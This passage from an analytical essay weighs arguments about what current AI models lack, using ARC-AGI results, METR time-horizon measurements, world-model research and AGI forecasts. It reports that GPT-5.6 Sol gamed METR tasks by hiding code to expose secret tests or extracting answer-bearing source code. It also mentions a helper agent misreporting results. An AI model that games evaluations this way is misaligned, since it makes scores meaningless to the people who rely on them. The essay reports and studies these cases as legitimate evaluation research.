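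2. A released model's parameters stay fixed, and whatever it picks up in a conversation is lost when the conversation ends.
3. Written instructions can't carry everything that a person learns this way.

So a model can't fully replace a worker, however well it reasons. This argument is independent of the first, because a system could learn a new game in ten minutes, better than any person, and remember nothing about it the next morning.

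AlphaStar's later record fits both explanations. Some top players suspected that its win rate leveled off because its league was small enough for the same people to meet it repeatedly and learn how to beat it. Bouchard expects a machine to have the advantage over a person in five games at one sitting, but the person to have it in a hundred games over a month. Either a slow learner or a fast learner that forgot every game would lose the longer match.

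### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests, which the ARC Prize foundation runs, bear mainly on the first argument. In ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A rule might turn every shape with a hole red and leave the others blue. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but often combines several rules. For example, shapes with holes might change color only if they touch the edge, and a small key in the corner might show the new color.

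ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. One of them is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on finishing the levels and on how many actions the player uses compared with people.

In May 2025, leading models solved about 3% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. By December, according to ARC Prize (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, and a system that made Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers had reached 54%. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November.

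In the contest for open systems, which have to run without internet access, the winning score also rose, from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize.

ARC-AGI-3 at first looked like strong support for the skeptics. When it came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. ARC Prize then studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that three kinds of reasoning error recurred across those runs.

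Some of the trouble had another cause, which OpenAI identified while examining GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores. A model plays through a harness, the software that shows it the game and passes back its moves. As OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains, the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the oldest moves disappeared too. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarize old material instead of losing it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output. By OpenAI's estimate, the average human tester would have scored 48%. (Every game is solvable by people, but most people waste moves or get stuck somewhere.)

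The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended the common setup as the fair way to compare models from different companies. ARC Prize has since begun to report two scores. One is for the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other is for a setup that uses the provider's context management, which preserves hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. The table gives percentages for four models released from September to November 2026.

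| Model | Standard setup | Provider's context management |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

The first row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The other standard scores come from a news report, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and are less certain. The Results page doesn't label the setup behind Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but if the reported standard score is right, the higher one must come from the provider's setup.

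### What the two setups show

Each row compares a model with itself, so the difference can't come from what the model knew or how it was trained. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of nearly every game when it used its own context management, so in the standard setup it mostly struggled to carry forward what it had found.

More reasoning before each move didn't make up for this. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% using its provider's context management, with reasoning effort set to none. Its best score in the standard setup was 34 points lower, at maximum effort. In that setup it did worse at low effort (17.5%) than with none (35.2%), which is hard to explain if the test measures reasoning alone.

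The standard score is better for ranking models, because a company can't improve it with special software. ARC Prize also thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the standard setup. But the provider's setup is better for comparing models with people, because it is closer to the conditions in which the human testers played. They could remember their own thoughts from one move to the next.

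ARC Prize found that in that setup, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The typical person's figure for each level was the median among those who completed it, out of roughly 500 members of the public. This is direct evidence against the claim that models need far more practice than people to learn something unfamiliar, at least in small games. Astra invented a compact notation for the state of each game, in which "retract10 to2" described one step of a plan. In a separate trial where it could also run code, it wrote a maze solver for the game with guards and then added programs for combat and patrols.

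Learning from little experience is different from using little energy. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity equivalent of a tester's brain activity costs about 0.6 cents for a 90-minute session of nine games. Astra's run through the semi-private test set at maximum effort cost $17,332. That price covers far more than electricity, but the gap is still enormous.

The games are also small closed worlds that always respond the same way to the same move. The provider's setup preserves what Astra learns within a run but doesn't change its parameters, so the near-perfect scores count heavily against the first argument and hardly at all against the second.

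### Practice for the test

A defender of the first argument could reply that developers trained their models for these tests. In 2025, ARC Prize found a sign of this in Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. Those are the right color codes for ARC puzzles, but the model's instructions had mentioned neither the test nor any colors. ARC Prize concluded that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC data, but couldn't tell whether Google had intended this or how much it had helped. Keeping the test puzzles private prevents a model from memorizing their answers, but developers can still train it on hundreds of thousands of similar puzzles.

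A model's scores on the two newer tests can also be far apart. On the Results page, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 83.9% and 72.44%. Skill with the static puzzles evidently doesn't ensure skill with the games, as one might expect if some of the puzzle skill came from practice with that format. But the two models' setups may differ, and that alone could explain much of the gap.

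Most of the counterevidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in the results. OpenAI points out that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a video game released after the model's training data ended. The game is a sequel to a well-known one, so the model probably had some relevant knowledge, but so would most human players. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* gives that score for Claude Opus 5 with the developers' own harness, while ARC Prize lists the same model at 30.16%. If the higher figure holds up, a model from July already had most of the ability needed.

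The cleanest test of the practice explanation would use a new format on the day it appears, before anyone can train for it, and leave the model's memory intact. ARC-AGI-3 was new at launch, but the models were tested without their memory intact. The early scores below 1% therefore exaggerate how badly models handled unfamiliar games, while the later scores near 100% may overstate their ability to handle something else unfamiliar.

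### Evolution as pre-training

Another reply is that hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped a newborn's brain, while a model begins training with random parameters. If evolution counts as human pre-training, AlphaStar's 60,000 years seem less excessive, and the fair comparison is between an adult and a fully trained model when both meet something new. ARC-AGI-3 is a comparison of this kind.

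The human genome is far too small to store what a model gets from trillions of tokens. It has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes, and none of it is about StarCraft or tax law. Evolution must therefore mainly have supplied a good way of learning. If so, people still learn more from each example than models do during training, and evolution explains why.

It is also irrelevant to the Monday correction. Whatever evolution contributed, the employee kept learning afterward, while the model's parameters didn't change.

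### Notes in place of memory

Defenders of current models answer the second argument by saying that long contexts and written notes can serve as memory. ARC-AGI-3 shows that they can for a game lasting several hundred moves, but a job produces much more material. Suppose an employee reads, hears and writes 20,000 words a day, or about 26,000 tokens. A window of 175,000 tokens, the size OpenAI used for the games, would be full in less than seven working days. A year of 250 working days would fill 37 windows, and a summary of that material would have to fit in one window with some room left for work.

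Summaries lose whatever seemed unimportant when the model wrote them. One remedy is to keep a complete record. Faisal describes how Alexis Fox and colleagues, whose method won first prize for papers in the 2026 contest, gave a model a full record of what it had seen and done and let it search that record with code. This solves the storage problem, but the model still has to recognize that there is something to look for, whereas the employee who asks about units before taking an order does so without looking anything up.

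Patel's own objection is that some skills can't be taught in writing. He imagines teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next student notes on what went wrong. No student would learn to play. The comparison is persuasive for skills that depend on practice, but less so for office work, where much of what a newcomer learns is a rule or fact that fits in a sentence. How much of a typical job depends on practice is an empirical question, and game scores don't measure it.

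### Learning that changes the parameters

The more direct solution is to keep training the model after its release. Parts of this already work. Some ARC contestants train on the test puzzles, using the worked examples but not the hidden answers. CompressARC, one of the prizewinning methods of 2025, starts with a random network of 76,000 parameters and trains it on a single puzzle for about 20 minutes. According to ARC Prize, it solves 20% of ARC-AGI-1 without having seen any other puzzle. Vakde describes a small model trained from scratch in an hour and a half in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, and it also scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard by the end of 2026.

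These results weaken the claim that neural networks need huge datasets to learn anything, because a thousand puzzles or fewer were enough for a useful level of skill. But the small networks learn only ARC puzzles, and CompressARC, which learns during the test, starts from scratch on each puzzle.

Accumulating skills is difficult because new training tends to damage old ones. In the Instella-MoE experiments, for example, training on precise instructions lowered the mathematics score, and distillation later restored it. DeepSeek also used distillation to merge its specialists into one model. A developer might therefore let copies of a model learn many jobs and combine the results every few months.

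That would be a slow, centralized form of continual learning. The developers in these cases knew which skills they wanted to protect and had teachers or tests for them. A model learning from one manager's remarks would have neither, and its experience would include confidential details that shouldn't reach other customers. It would also have to learn from a single remark about pallets, so continual learning by updating the parameters requires the sample efficiency that pre-training lacks.

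### Which predictions have held up

ARC Prize expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after models could finish the games. Its own results for GPT-6 Astra refuted that within six months. Bouchard wrote in November 2025 that language models had not produced one correct, novel idea in any scientific or academic field, and doubted that scaling them a millionfold would change this. OpenAI now credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. If the proof is sound, Bouchard's doubt was misplaced, although the methods behind the newer models differ from scaling in the narrow sense.

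Bouchard also gave general intelligence a less than 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving by the end of 2032. An arrival before then would count against the forecast, which can't be borne out until 2033. Karpathy's estimate of about a decade extends even later. One of Bouchard's main reasons was that models were weak at learning unfamiliar tasks, but they have improved so quickly on the tests built to measure this that such extreme confidence is now hard to defend. The claim that released models don't learn lastingly from use has held up better, since the best results of 2026 come from managing the context without changing the model.

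Chollet has proposed that general intelligence will arrive when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. ARC Prize plans a fourth test for early 2027, which Faisal says is aimed at creating original ideas. Most people don't find that easy, so a low score would be weak evidence about whether AI meets Chollet's criterion. A test closer to the criterion would give an AI an unfamiliar job for a month, with ordinary corrections from a manager, and compare its work in the first and fourth weeks.

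## Explanations from weak long-term action and missing experience of the world

A month on the job would also test whether a model can keep a long project on track. A chat model may answer every question about a project correctly and still be unable to carry it out. One explanation is that small errors add up over a long task. Another is that training lacks either contact with the physical world or goals with real consequences. Critics first made these arguments about models that only write text. The arguments are weaker against agents, which can run programs, see what happens and try again.

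### Errors that add up

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, put the argument about errors into a formula in talks he gave in 2023. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

P = (1 − e)^n

The same formula applies to the steps of a project. An agent that has a 99% chance of getting each step right will complete 100 steps without an error 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. LeCun thought only a major redesign could fix this.

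The formula treats every error as final. People make many mistakes and still finish projects because they notice most of them. Suppose the agent errs on 1% of its steps but catches and repairs nine errors out of ten. Only 0.1% of steps leave lasting damage, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. If it repairs 99 errors out of 100, the chance is 99%. Over a long task, the share of errors the agent catches can matter more than how often it errs. An agent can run its program and see it crash, but a chat model writing a single answer can only reread its own text.

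The formula also treats errors as independent accidents, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, count against this. METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has agents attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually makes six attempts per task. If each attempt had an even chance of success, all six would end the same way only 3% of the time. So failure depends largely on what a task requires, and much less on how many chances the agent has to make a mistake.

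### METR's time horizons

From these attempts METR fits a curve for each agent:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). A two-hour horizon describes how difficult the work is, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

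METR (2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. If the rate of fatal errors per hour of work had been constant, the 80% horizon would have been nearly four hours. The agent therefore failed more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant error rate predicts. Part of the discrepancy comes from a few failures on very easy tasks, which flatten the whole curve of success rate against task length. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours and the 80% horizon rose to more than two.

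Horizons have grown quickly. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated 50% horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Horizons doubled every 196 days on average since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper on the measure, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of tools. One would expect these improvements if agents were catching more of their errors, and they came without the redesign that LeCun considered necessary.

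METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it used until November 2026. That set has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Only 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. A few tasks can therefore change a strong model's result substantially. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to about seven.

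Cheating makes long time-horizon estimates even less certain. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes hid code in its submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, or extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Its 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours if these attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

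The growth rate is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But multiplying task length by the same amount may not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases, so some of the early growth was easier to achieve than it looked.

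### Real projects

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program can score. METR also bases its human times on people new to the project, who take longer than people who already know it. METR therefore says that an eight-hour horizon would not allow AI to automate all jobs.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

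In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on real tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's measure are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap comes from how METR counts people's time, since an expert in the field may need only a tenth of the time it assigns to a task. Even a tenfold correction would leave a three- to fourfold gap, though the OpenAI figure includes Naam's own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

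*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of a long project. The researchers gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

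Accumulated errors were not the reason. The agents did all the engineering unaided, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve. In five cases a helper agent misreported a result, and the agent in charge caught the mistake each time.

The agents failed to correct larger mistakes. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six approaches on small datasets, rejected them all within 14 hours, and spent much of the remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that nothing would work. One of the original authors called this a huge leap from a few failed attempts. The agents' own reviewing tools produced many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats and never started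 again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the team were already known as skeptics of runaway AI progress. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same problems. An earlier agent with a similar setup had built and released an iPhone app by itself, so these systems don't fail just because a task is long.

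*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's measurements, which have since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress continued on tasks with checkable results, but models did worse on work that required judgment. METR's staff didn't find a single AI-designed evaluation useful. A better version of the error argument, then, is that agents repair mistakes that cause a visible failure, such as a crash, but tend to persist in mistakes that only good judgment would reveal.

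### Learning about the world from text

LeCun's main argument is that text leaves out knowledge a system needs for planning. To plan, a system has to predict what its actions will do, and children mostly learn to make these predictions by watching and handling things, long before they can read. He often points out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 20 megabytes a second, the child has received about 10^15 bytes, some 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model.

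That comparison counts bytes, not useful information, and one moment of vision is nearly the same as the next. People blind from birth receive almost none of this data and are still generally intelligent, although they learn by touching things and moving around.

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun instead proposes a system built around a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and a possible action. The system would use this model to predict the results of several plans, then choose the plan that best meets its objectives. It couldn't predict every pixel, because nobody can foresee how each leaf in the background will move. LeCun's design, the joint embedding predictive architecture, therefore converts scenes into compact lists of numbers and predicts only those numbers. If a cup slides off a table, the model should predict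 that the cup will fall and can ignore the leaves.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta tested this approach in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They trained a model on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could then plan the movements of a robot arm that picked up and placed objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. This is a success for the design, but these tasks need only short plans, so the result doesn't show that such systems will manage long projects better than language models do.

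Researchers can test whether training on sequences of symbols can produce a world model. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal state, and when they altered that state, its predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark found that the internal states of Llama 2 models encode the approximate latitude and longitude of places.

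Such models can still be patchy. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. The best network nearly always gave legal turns, but the street map implied by its answers contained impossible streets. When the researchers closed 1% of the real streets, the network's accuracy fell from almost 100% to 67%. A network with a poor map can evidently predict well in familiar conditions but make more mistakes when it has to take a detour.

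These experiments disprove the strong claim that prediction from symbols yields no model of the world. The weaker claim, that the resulting models break down in unusual situations, is still plausible, although the Othello and taxi networks were small and had no other training. Current chat models also learn from images, so an argument about text alone no longer applies to them. A lack of physical experience also doesn't explain much about the rejected papers, since that research took place entirely on computers. It better explains why chat models can't do physical work, which many definitions of general intelligence don't require.

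### Goals and consequences

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in a September 2025 conversation with Dwarkesh Patel that intelligence means achieving goals, and that a language model has no goals in the relevant sense. In his view, it learns to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen, so events in the world can't prove its predictions wrong.

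Training on approval doesn't solve the problem, because a judge usually reads an answer before anyone acts on it. Suppose a chat model suggests baking a cake for far too long. A rater who finds the recipe clear and friendly approves it, and the training data never shows that the cake burned. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want rewards that come from results, such as a report from someone who ate the cake, or a user's heart rate and sleep when the goal is better health. The agents they propose would learn from a continuous stream of their own actions over months or years. They add that rewards based on a rater's expectations limit an agent to what the rater can recognize as good.

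RLVR partly answers this objection. When a program fails its tests, the model learns from a consequence that no human rater supplied. Silver and Sutton themselves cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker. Agents that train on software tasks also act, see results and receive a reward for success. GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to pursue a goal, though the wrong one, when it searched for hidden tests. METR notes that prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

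So Sutton's description fits a chat model trained only by imitation and approval much better than it fits the leading systems of 2026. However, the training of those systems still differs from what he wants, because developers choose the tasks and write the checks in advance, most tasks end within hours, and a released model stops learning from its results. Sutton also told Patel that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is very different from learning how the empirical world behaves. Reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction. The agents in the research experiment did worst on that kind of decision, so a lack of consequences to learn from may explain their failure better than a lack of physical experience does. Nobody has yet shown this by training a model on the results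 of whole research projects.

### More of the same training

The rival view is that no ingredient is missing and today's methods will overcome the remaining weaknesses if developers keep improving and scaling up those methods. The best general evidence for this view is that weaknesses critics thought were permanent have shrunk, including the inability to finish long software tasks and the failures on ARC-AGI described earlier.

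Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's November 2026 findings from inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the company's own research, though with great uncertainty. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but said it had no confidence in that conclusion.

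Some specialists had expected much less. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the evidence that METR had found most useful. The estimate also rests on tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate overall progress. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. If METR is right, the report supports continued research along current lines more than simply scaling up the same training.

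Even some people who expect general intelligence soon doubt that the pace will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets.

Forecasts have nevertheless become more urgent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, who now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, with AI systems rapidly improving their successors. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Most people in the AI safety community still think the gravest dangers are more likely a few years away than a few months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a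 fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Fully automated AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| *METR Time Horizons* | Early 2026 | General intelligence | Median of three years |
| Bouchard | November 2025 | General intelligence | Under 0.1% by the end of 2032 |
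| Karpathy | 2025 | General intelligence | About a decade |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 |

The rows are only loosely comparable. An AI that automated AI research might still be unable to do many other jobs, and the survey asked about physical work too. The older forecasts also predate most of the results described here.

How accurate *AI 2027* looks depends on the measure. Naam calculates that the original scenario overstated the length of real tasks that AI can now do by a factor of more than 100. The twofold speedup at Anthropic, however, came several months ahead of the scenario's schedule by Mowshowitz's calculation. Both can be true if AI speeds up research mainly by doing the parts whose results can be checked, while people decide what to try. How much AI can speed up research this way depends on how much of AI research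 needs the judgment that the agents lacked, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know.
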